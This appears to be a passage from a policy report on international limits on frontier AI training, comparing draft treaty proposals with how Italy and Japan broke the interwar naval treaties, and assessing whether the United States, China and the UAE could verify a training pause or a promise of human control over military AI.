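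Belfield's proposal starts with companies, which would first tell their own government about planned frontier training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting. They would also have to protect their models from theft and let independent testers examine them before release. To catch secret runs, an auditor could send coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to respond in time might be running undeclared training. The auditor would learn nothing else about the chip's work.

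In the second stage, an International AI Agency would check whether each government's rules met a common standard, and countries that failed would lose the right to import advanced chips. A company that broke its government's rules might also lose access to chips. That would punish a new company severely, but an established developer could keep using the chips it already had.

Belfield's plan would be easier to begin, because a government could adopt the first steps alone. But it sets no ceiling on training, so a government could approve ever larger runs and still comply, as long as it judged them safe. Scher and colleagues' plan gives other governments something definite to check, but it demands much more of the governments that sign. They accept that neither the United States nor China is currently worried enough to do so. Their proposed ban on research is the hardest part to verify. They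 would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills.

### Objections to concentrated state power

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that gathers chips in known places, monitors training and keeps track of researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Scher and colleagues would limit the danger from governments by defining the new powers narrowly, making their use public and sharing control between countries.

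This reply is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon. Those who doubt this will see a definite loss of freedom and only a speculative danger, so they will care much more about the safeguards. One weakness in the draft's safeguards is that its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China, each able to veto the technical body's decisions. The paper defends this as a reflection of who has power over AI, but other countries would still have to accept limits that those two governments could relax together.

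Full public ownership raises a different worry, because the government would also be the developers' most powerful customer. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. A state-owned Anthropic could not have refused unless Congress had written the restriction into law. Supporters can answer that an elected government has a better claim to make such decisions than a company's founders, and Sanders says his board would be accountable to the public. But the president, who commands the Pentagon, would also appoint that board.

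A government with weak formal powers can still interfere in a company's affairs. In November 2026, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. Mint reports that the board allegedly acted under intense lobbying from the White House, which owned no shares in Nvidia. A licensing law that required officials to give reasons and let companies appeal would give the government more power over training, but it could make this kind of pressure harder to apply.

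## Governments that owned their ships and broke the limits

Italy and Japan owned every warship in their fleets, and both built cruisers heavier than the naval treaties allowed. Japan then left the treaty system. Both governments could have complied, because their navies would have followed orders to stay within the limits.

The limits applied to standard displacement, which the UK Treaty Series text defines as the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The 1922 treaty required governments to report this figure for their new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not for their own cruisers.

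| Cruisers | Builders | Limit or declared weight (tons) | Actual weight (tons) | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorizia (Italy, 1931) | Private yard | Limit of 10,000 | 11,712 | The navy approved an overweight design |
| Myōkō class (Japan, 1928–29) | Two navy yards, two private yards | Limit of 10,000 | 11,633 | Mostly a design overrun |
| Mogami class (Japan, 1935–37) | Two navy yards, two private yards | 8,500 declared | About 11,000 | A false declaration, then an overrun |

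### The Gorizia at Gibraltar

In the late 1920s some Italian naval leaders wanted cruisers with much thicker armor than their newest ships had. They asked for a 200-millimeter armor belt, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of 32 knots, but the designers could not fit all this within the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. Before any yard had laid a keel, the naval command agreed to break the limit, though it told the designers to save weight where they could. They thinned the belt to 150 millimeters and left out the torpedo tubes. Even so, the four ships of the Zara class came out at least 1,300 tons over the limit.

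Britain got its proof by chance. In August 1936 Gorizia, one of the four, was returning from a naval review in Germany when a tank of aircraft fuel exploded near Tangier. The ship went to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs, where British officials examined it in dry dock and concluded that it was over the limit. Britain made no formal complaint. According to Last Stand on Zombie Island, a military history blog, the officials reported the excess to their superiors, and Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden never raised it with Rome. A blog is weak evidence for what Eden knew, but this account is consistent with the lack of a formal complaint.

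By then Gorizia had been in service for more than four and a half years, and the treaty had four months left to run. A complaint would have gained Britain little, because the treaty set no penalty for an overweight ship and the most a party could demand was a conference.

Italy treated battleships in much the same way. According to Navy General Board, a naval history website, only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to meet the limits when they designed new battleships in the mid-1930s. Italy's Littorio, begun in 1934, displaced about 40,000 tons, above the limit of 35,000, though the treaty expired before the ship was finished.

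### Japanese cruisers: overruns and a false figure

The Myōkō class's excess weight looks more like a mistake. The finished ships weighed about 14 percent more than planned for the same load. This made them worse at sea and cut their range from 8,000 nautical miles to 7,000, which no navy would have chosen. But Japan added another 680 tons in refits between 1934 and 1936, when the navy must have known the ships were already too heavy, so a mistake cannot explain the refits.

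Japan understated the weight of its Mogami-class cruisers. The London Treaty of 1930 allowed it 100,450 tons of cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less, so declaring a lower weight for each ship left room for more ships. Japan announced 8,500 tons for each Mogami, when the true design weight was 9,500. At about 11,000 tons each, the four ships would have used 10,000 more tons than Japan declared, about a tenth of the quota.

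Much of the remaining excess came from bad engineering. According to Navypedia, an online warship reference, the navy lowered the cruisers' superstructures and removed a planned seaplane hangar because the torpedo boat Tomozuru had capsized in March 1934. Mogami's hull then proved too weak in its trials. The navy also had to widen the ships to make them stable, which added weight and slowed them by two knots.

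When naval intelligence told the British navy's chief designer the announced weight of the Mogami cruisers in 1935, he said the Japanese must be lying or building their ships out of cardboard. He was partly right on both counts, given how weak the hulls were. Newspapers had already published enough to make an expert suspicious. *The Naval Race*, an article from November 1933, warned Australians that their own cruisers could neither outgun nor outrun a Mogami.

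Rivals who knew that a figure was false still had to estimate the true one. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American recognition sheet, lists 8,500 tons as "official" and 14,000 as "estimated". Japan had by then rebuilt the ships with 8-inch guns, which took them above 13,000 tons, so the estimate was reasonably close. The designers had planned to change the guns from the start. An inspector who boarded Mogami in 1935 could have caught the excess weight, but would have found guns that complied with the treaty.

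A government could own its ships, intend to comply, and still exceed the limits without its political leaders knowing. The British cruiser Kent probably had a standard displacement of about 10,600 tons after later alterations, and the Admiralty may never have told ministers.

### Whether state ownership kept the secret

Private yards built half of the Myōkō and Mogami ships, and a private yard built Gorizia, so secrecy in Japan and Italy did not depend on the state owning the builder. It depended more on the state being the only customer. A company that exposed its navy's false figures would have risked losing its warship orders, and its employees could have faced prosecution. In Germany, the journalists who revealed secret rearmament went to prison.

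The navies also controlled most of what outsiders could check. They approved the designs, ran the trials and announced the results. Britain could read most of the messages delegations exchanged with their governments around the 1930 London conference, but diplomats would not normally mention a cruiser's true weight in them. British suspicion of Mogami began with an implausible announcement and the proof about Gorizia came from an accident, so neither required anyone at a shipyard to reveal anything.

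AI developers seem more likely to leak. They employ foreign researchers, who can move to a competitor or return home, and they have thousands of customers, so a government can't keep them quiet by threatening to withhold its orders. They also have to tell investors information that a navy would classify, such as Anthropic's computing commitments, and some of their financial papers have leaked.

But these disclosures are mostly about money, and a training run can cost too little to stand out. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, which is less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would cost about $1.4 million. Outsiders could learn from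 published accounts that a company was building data centers for a much larger program, but not that it had broken a limit once.

Commercial secrecy also hides much of what AI developers do. Developers keep their training methods from competitors, and customers can't notice a model that a company uses only internally. A company that broke a limit without its government's knowledge would have strong reason to maintain this secrecy, and could tell its staff that it was for ordinary business reasons.

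Private ownership probably makes a large, long-running violation harder to hide, especially one the government ordered. It does much less to expose a single run. A government could also weaken this effect by classifying a developer's work and restricting the project to citizens with security clearances. Another country would therefore be unwise to rely on leaks instead of inspection. The Gorizia case also suggests that even solid evidence is of little use to a government that doesn't want a confrontation.

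### Japan gives notice

Japan could legally escape the limits. Article XXIII of the 1922 treaty let any party end it on 31 December 1936 by giving written notice at least two years earlier, without stating a reason. The treaty would then end for all five countries, which had to hold a conference within a year of the notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. The conference opened in London the following December, and Japan walked out in January 1936.

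A party that thought a change in circumstances had harmed its security could also call a conference to revise the treaty, and a party at war could suspend most of its obligations. But Japan's main grievance dated from the start of the treaty. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* attributes Japan's refusal to extend the limits to its second-class status beside the United States and Britain. According to Costlow, on the day Japan accepted the lower ratio, a senior naval officer, Katō Kanji, shouted in tears that war with America had begun for him. Japan's defense policy came to treat the United States as an inevitable enemy.

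Japan's rivals had two years' warning but made only limited use of it. The United States was already building toward its quotas under the act of 1934, but Congress did not authorize a fleet larger than those quotas allowed until May 1938, almost three and a half years after Japan gave notice. Costlow, following the naval historian John Maurer, argues that this slow start tempted Japanese naval leaders to think they could match the American and British fleets.

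Japan had also prepared to exceed the limits before it left the treaty. It laid down Mogami in 1931 with a later change of guns in mind. Its designers were working on the giant battleship Yamato before the limits expired, which was allowed because the treaty restricted building and acquiring ships, not designing them.

### Exit terms for an AI agreement

In July 2026 Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, published *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which proposes how countries might leave or relax a limit on AI training. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed on a maximum amount of computing power for a training run, while some less capable countries stay outside the agreement. He also assumes that no country can switch off another's chips, so a government's main reason to comply is that a violation would damage its reputation.

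Finke examined eight earlier agreements, including the Washington Treaty, and found that none specified when its purpose would have been achieved. They mostly explained how a dissatisfied country could leave. He wants an AI agreement to set conditions for raising the limit too, but doubts that anyone can yet write good ones. He thinks a condition should reflect whether AI has become safer, leave governments some freedom, be verifiable and, ideally, have worked before. The first two matter most to him, but meeting them makes a condition harder to verify. A five-year time limit is easy to verify but doesn't show whether AI is safer. Progress in safety research is a better indicator but is harder to measure.

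He therefore suggests starting with the limit and leaving the conditions for later. A new organization would spend five years working out what countries must do about AI systems beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The governments would then have to agree to its conditions.

| Term | Washington Treaty | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First period | Until the end of 1936 | Five years |
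| What follows | The treaty continues until two years after any party gives notice | New conditions, a two-year extension or termination |
| Leaving early | Not allowed, though a party at war can suspend most duties | Allowed after "extraordinary events" |
| Notice | Two years | Four months |
| Effect on the others | The treaty ends for everyone | They can continue without the country that left |

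The four-month figure comes from the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and begins building a data center for them. The members would need to be free to train larger models before that country finished building.

The Japanese case involves a different danger, that of a member leaving. A member of an AI agreement might already have large data centers serving customers, and could switch them to training on the day its notice expired. The other members would then have four months' warning, and how quickly they could respond would matter more than how long a building takes to construct. In 1922 the negotiators allowed three years to build a replacement battleship, so two years' notice covered most of the construction time. An AI agreement could not offer that much protection unless it also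 limited the data centers.

But the other members might respond faster than the US Navy did, because AI developers don't have to wait for Congress to fund them and would probably restart training as soon as the law let them.

Finke worries that a fixed end date would let developers prepare for the day the limit expired. The Mogami class suggests he is right and that a government might prepare in the same way with property it owns. His five-year term has this weakness too, because the agreement could end if the members failed to agree on new conditions. A member that wanted to leave could refuse every proposal and prepare in the meantime.

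Requiring an extraordinary event before withdrawal would probably not have kept Japan in the naval treaty. Japan had no sudden emergency in 1934, but it could have cited American cruiser building or its own security, and no court would have overruled it. Finke's other examples are not much more encouraging. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many countries still don't recognize that withdrawal.

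His least convincing suggestion is to drop the withdrawal clause if every country able to develop frontier AI has joined. He supports this partly with the relative success of the Washington Treaty, but that treaty had an exit clause that required no reason, and Japan used it to end the treaty. (His appendix says Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period, but it did so less than 13 years after signing.) The better lesson from 1922 may be that no country could leave in peacetime during the treaty's first 13 years in force. Few governments would accept such a long commitment on a technology that changes as fast as AI.

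Removing the right to leave might also have encouraged more cheating. Finke himself expects governments to be more likely to break an agreement that gives them too little freedom. The right to leave doesn't guarantee honesty, since Japan falsified Mogami's weight while it had that right. But Japan gave its rivals two years' notice that the limits would end, whereas they learned Gorizia's weight by accident after the ship had been at sea for years.

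Each country could use such a warning only if its domestic law matched the exit terms. If Congress banned large training runs to carry out an agreement and China then gave four months' notice of withdrawal, American developers would remain bound until Congress repealed the ban, unless the law let the president lift it when the notice expired.

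## Testing two promises about AI: a pause in training and human control of military decisions

Suppose the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, which hosts data centers for foreign companies, agree that for twelve months nobody in their jurisdictions will carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. No government has offered this, but it is a fair test of what each could deliver.

According to the US Treasury secretary, President Trump and President Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That promise would mostly restrict armed forces, which both governments command, whereas a pause in training would mostly restrict private companies.

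### Which training runs to prohibit

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which only four set a ceiling on training. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose 10²⁵, and Miotti and Aguirre both chose 10²⁷.

The table shows what it would take to break each limit within a year, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent.

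| Proposal | Limit (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 80 | $1.4 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 800 | $14 million |
| Miotti, Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 80,000 | $1.4 billion |

Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs. Outside estimates for 2025 go up to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed every run that year. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ is about one five-hundredth of the highest estimate. They set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. It would rule out training runs the size of those for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁴.

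Perhaps ten companies, using a few dozen sites, could break a training limit of 10²⁷ operations. Thousands of companies and universities could afford to break a limit of 10²⁴, though few would have a reason to. The eighty chips needed to break the lower limit would fit in a single room, where intelligence agencies would probably struggle to find them. The lower limit would therefore be harder to check, although it would restrain AI more.

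None of these limits would affect models that already exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it, which might be prohibitively difficult. This is a good argument for pausing early, because a pause that starts too late could stop training as intended and still leave the danger in place.

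### The United States

No American official can order a developer to stop a training run just because a treaty forbids it, but the president could ask. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations, a request might be enough for a year, since few companies could exceed it and OpenAI has already paused some training on its own. He would also have to ask start-ups, universities and anyone else who rents chips if the limit were 10²⁴.

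A real prohibition would need an act of Congress, which usually takes much longer than the twelve months the pause would last. With a delay of eighteen months, like the one before the American chemical weapons law, the pause would end before American law required anyone to observe it. The government would do better to get the law passed first and begin the twelve months when it takes effect.

The law would have to cover data centers as well as developers, because a foreign company can rent American computers to train its own model. An export order like the one against Fable 5 would not help with that.

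American developers could also train models abroad. At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centers in other countries, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such a ban would not affect existing data centers abroad or those that foreign companies build. A licence requirement attached to American chips could cover both.

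Foreign shareholders could not block the pause, and their claims for compensation would probably be small or fail. The developers' bills are a bigger obstacle. If all training, research and internal use stopped for twelve months, Anthropic would have to find other uses for about $47 billion of computing capacity, though a ban on large training runs alone would free up less.

The government would not need to own any AI developers. Licences and inspectors would be enough for large training runs, though probably not for a secret run on eighty chips.

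The greatest doubt is whether this administration would want to keep the promise. Before Xi visited Washington in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). After Shenzhen he said he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead". Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, so they are asking the administration to do something it has said it won't do.

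Some members of Congress want a pause. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for one in November and said it could not wait until 2027. Even with her party in control of both chambers from January, a bill would have to get past Trump's veto.

### China

The Chinese government could probably stop most large training runs by instructing the developers to stop. To make the pause public and formal, it would need a new rule, because its existing AI rules exempt models not offered to the public. The State Council, China's cabinet, could issue that rule without a vote in the legislature. Foreign shareholders in companies such as Alibaba would have little chance of preventing it, and the government would not need to nationalize the companies.

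The Chinese government would have less control over Chinese companies' work in foreign data centers, and keeping its promise there would partly depend on American chip rules. Those rules may not help for long. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they can still buy, because China is trying to develop its own. He thinks China's chips are many years behind.

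China might also object to the terms, because a pause would freeze the American lead for a year. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage AI's risks jointly while keeping its advantage, and a pause would fit that description.

If China did agree, its main difficulty would be proving it had complied. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume the other is hiding chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so even one successful secret program could matter.

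*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem mathematically. In the model, the country that is behind advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. It has less to learn from the leader as it catches up, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than its initial lead suggests.

The model also gives a reason to keep a pause short. Countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret program needs less and less time to reach the level where everyone else stopped. If computing power doubled over the year, a secret run that would have taken six months at the start would take three at the end, and the other country would have less time to notice and respond.

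Gan finds that cooperation can last while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In one example, this holds until month 18.9. A twelve-month pause with a six-month extension would fit within that limit, but a second full year would not. The month depends on the numbers chosen for the example, so it is a poor guide to when a real agreement would fail. The argument that cooperation has a time limit is more convincing, provided that countries keep adding chips.

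### The United Arab Emirates

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with close ties to the government, has been developing a data center campus with American partners. They planned to eventually reach 5 gigawatts, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Foreign customers are the main reason to build on that scale, so a pause in training that covered only Emirati developers would miss most of the campus's computing power.

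The government also has its own AI developer. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion pieces of text. By the usual formula, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the proposed limit. The institute trained the model on Amazon's cloud computers, so the government would have to restrict its researchers as well as the data centers on its territory.

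It could do that quickly, because its parliament, the Federal National Council, is mainly advisory and its rulers can make law by decree. They could also cut off power to a data center that broke the rules. But they would first have to know what its customers were doing, and that would require declarations and inspectors.

The pause would cost the government money as both an investor and a landlord. Its fund MGX owns shares in Anthropic and SpaceX. A 200-megawatt site might hold about 140,000 H100s, which would bring in roughly $2.5 billion a year at $2 an hour each. The site would lose only the revenue from prohibited training, and it might find other customers for those chips. If the government refused to join, the United States could still use its control over chip exports to enforce much of the pause there.

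The delays and costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Country | Power it has | Power it lacks | Act needed | Likely delay | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Control over exports of models and chips | Power to stop a private run because a treaty forbids it | An act of Congress covering developers, data centers and American chips abroad | Six months to three years, including inspections | Inspectors, and up to $47 billion of computing for Anthropic alone to use in other ways |
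| China | Instructions to developers and control of sites in China | Proof that a rival would accept, and access to sites abroad | A State Council regulation and an agreement to admit inspectors | Weeks for the order, a year or more for inspections | Unused computing power and the risk of exposing secrets |
| United Arab Emirates | Decrees, power supply and control of its own institute | Knowledge of what foreign customers train | A decree requiring declarations and inspections | One to six months | Part of about $2.5 billion a year in rent for each 200 megawatts |

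### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The American account comes mainly from Bessent, who described the military agreement to CNBC on 20 November. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI. Later in the interview he said both sides had agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

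These three promises differ enough in scope that a government could routinely break the broadest while keeping the narrowest. "Any military decisions" would include an air defense system choosing which incoming missile to shoot down. "Major military actions" would probably leave out a single drone strike. A rule about launching an operation might require a person only at the start, after which machines could choose every target.

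China's official account was more general. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report did not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words at the White House in September, so they don't show that he made a new commitment in Shenzhen. They don't contradict Bessent either, since the AI to be kept under human control would presumably include AI in weapons.

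There is no evidence that anyone signed the military promise. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump and Xi did issue a declaration with President Putin that day, promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Putin said the declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

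Trump's account suggests that the work on AI had hardly begun. He told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

An earlier agreement was clearer. In November 2024, the White House published a statement that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That covered far fewer decisions than Bessent described, but at least the United States put it in writing.

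Governments can sometimes bind themselves without signing anything. In 1933 an international court held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation, but there was a record of what the minister had said. In this case, an American official has described the promise in three ways and China has not publicly confirmed any of them, so it would be very hard to show that either country legally owed the other anything.

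### Control without proof

Both leaders have the power to keep the promise, since Trump commands the American armed forces and Xi chairs the commission that commands China's. Either could order that human approval be required, without buying a company or asking a legislature. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgment in military AI, and Frudd reports that neither has passed. Trump can still give the order without a law from Congress, but he or a successor would be free to withdraw it.

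Private companies have less influence over a promise to keep military decisions under human control than they would over a training pause. A developer could refuse to supply a model for autonomous weapons, as Anthropic did, but that would help the government keep this promise. Shareholders would have little reason to object to requiring an officer's approval for an attack. Moving the work abroad would not avoid the rule, because forces stationed overseas still take orders from home.

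The promise, as Bessent described it, would not stop an American or Chinese company from selling autonomous weapons to another country. The Washington Treaty had a jurisdiction clause that covered warships built for foreign customers.

Both militaries also have reasons to reduce human involvement. In September Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has looked to AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Waiting for a person to approve each step would slow those decisions.

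The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare is a further reason for caution. The refusal is compatible with a promise of human control over major operations, because the Pentagon could want autonomy only for smaller attacks, but it is much harder to reconcile with a promise of human control over every military decision.

Even a sincere order might achieve little. Suppose an AI system recommends 120 targets an hour and one officer must decide whether to approve each one. The officer has thirty seconds per target and may simply approve whatever the system suggests, which would still fulfill the promise to involve a human in every decision. Liao worries about this kind of dependence on AI under the pressure of war.

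A rival could not easily tell whether a human had controlled a military decision. A satellite might photograph the result of a strike, but it could not show which officer approved it or how long the officer spent on the decision. The battlefield could provide some evidence. If jamming had cut a drone's radio link and the drone then attacked a vehicle that had only just arrived, nobody could have approved that target. But such evidence would usually come after fighting had started, and it would show more about a single weapon than about who had decided to begin a major operation.

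TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the promise. The two countries agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which either could use to ask about a suspicious attack. But *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it was unclear which incidents would qualify.

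### Where a reasonable judge could differ

Neither promise is currently a binding commitment. If the United States signed the training pause, it would have a legal obligation to China that it did not yet have the power to fulfil. It does have the power to keep military decisions under human control, but it probably has no legal obligation to do so, and China could not tell whether it had complied.

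Approving a voluntary American pause with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP seems too generous, because one company that left could give the others a strong reason to follow. Someone who trusted the developers more might still approve it, since it would last only a year and only a few companies would have to cooperate. China's government seems better able than the American government to stop the work but less able to prove that it has, so how the two compare depends on which ability matters more.

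How we judge the military promise also depends on whether we think fear of a response in kind matters more than legal form. If it does, as Lamberth and Scharre argue, an unsigned promise could still be useful, since both countries have good reason to fear a war that a machine starts by mistake. But a country can respond in kind only if it notices a violation, so this argument applies better to weapons that behave visibly differently with and without human control.

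The most valuable addition for a pause in training would be an American law that lets officials stop a training run solely because it exceeds a treaty limit. With that law, the United States could credibly promise to stop large runs, though it would still struggle to find small ones. China would gain most from letting foreign inspectors into its data centers, because its government's power to order a halt is already fairly clear.

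The most useful power for testing the military promise would be a right to examine, after a serious incident, the record of who approved an attack. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as a major military action. Each would then have to let the other see how its officers choose targets, and trust that nobody had altered the record.
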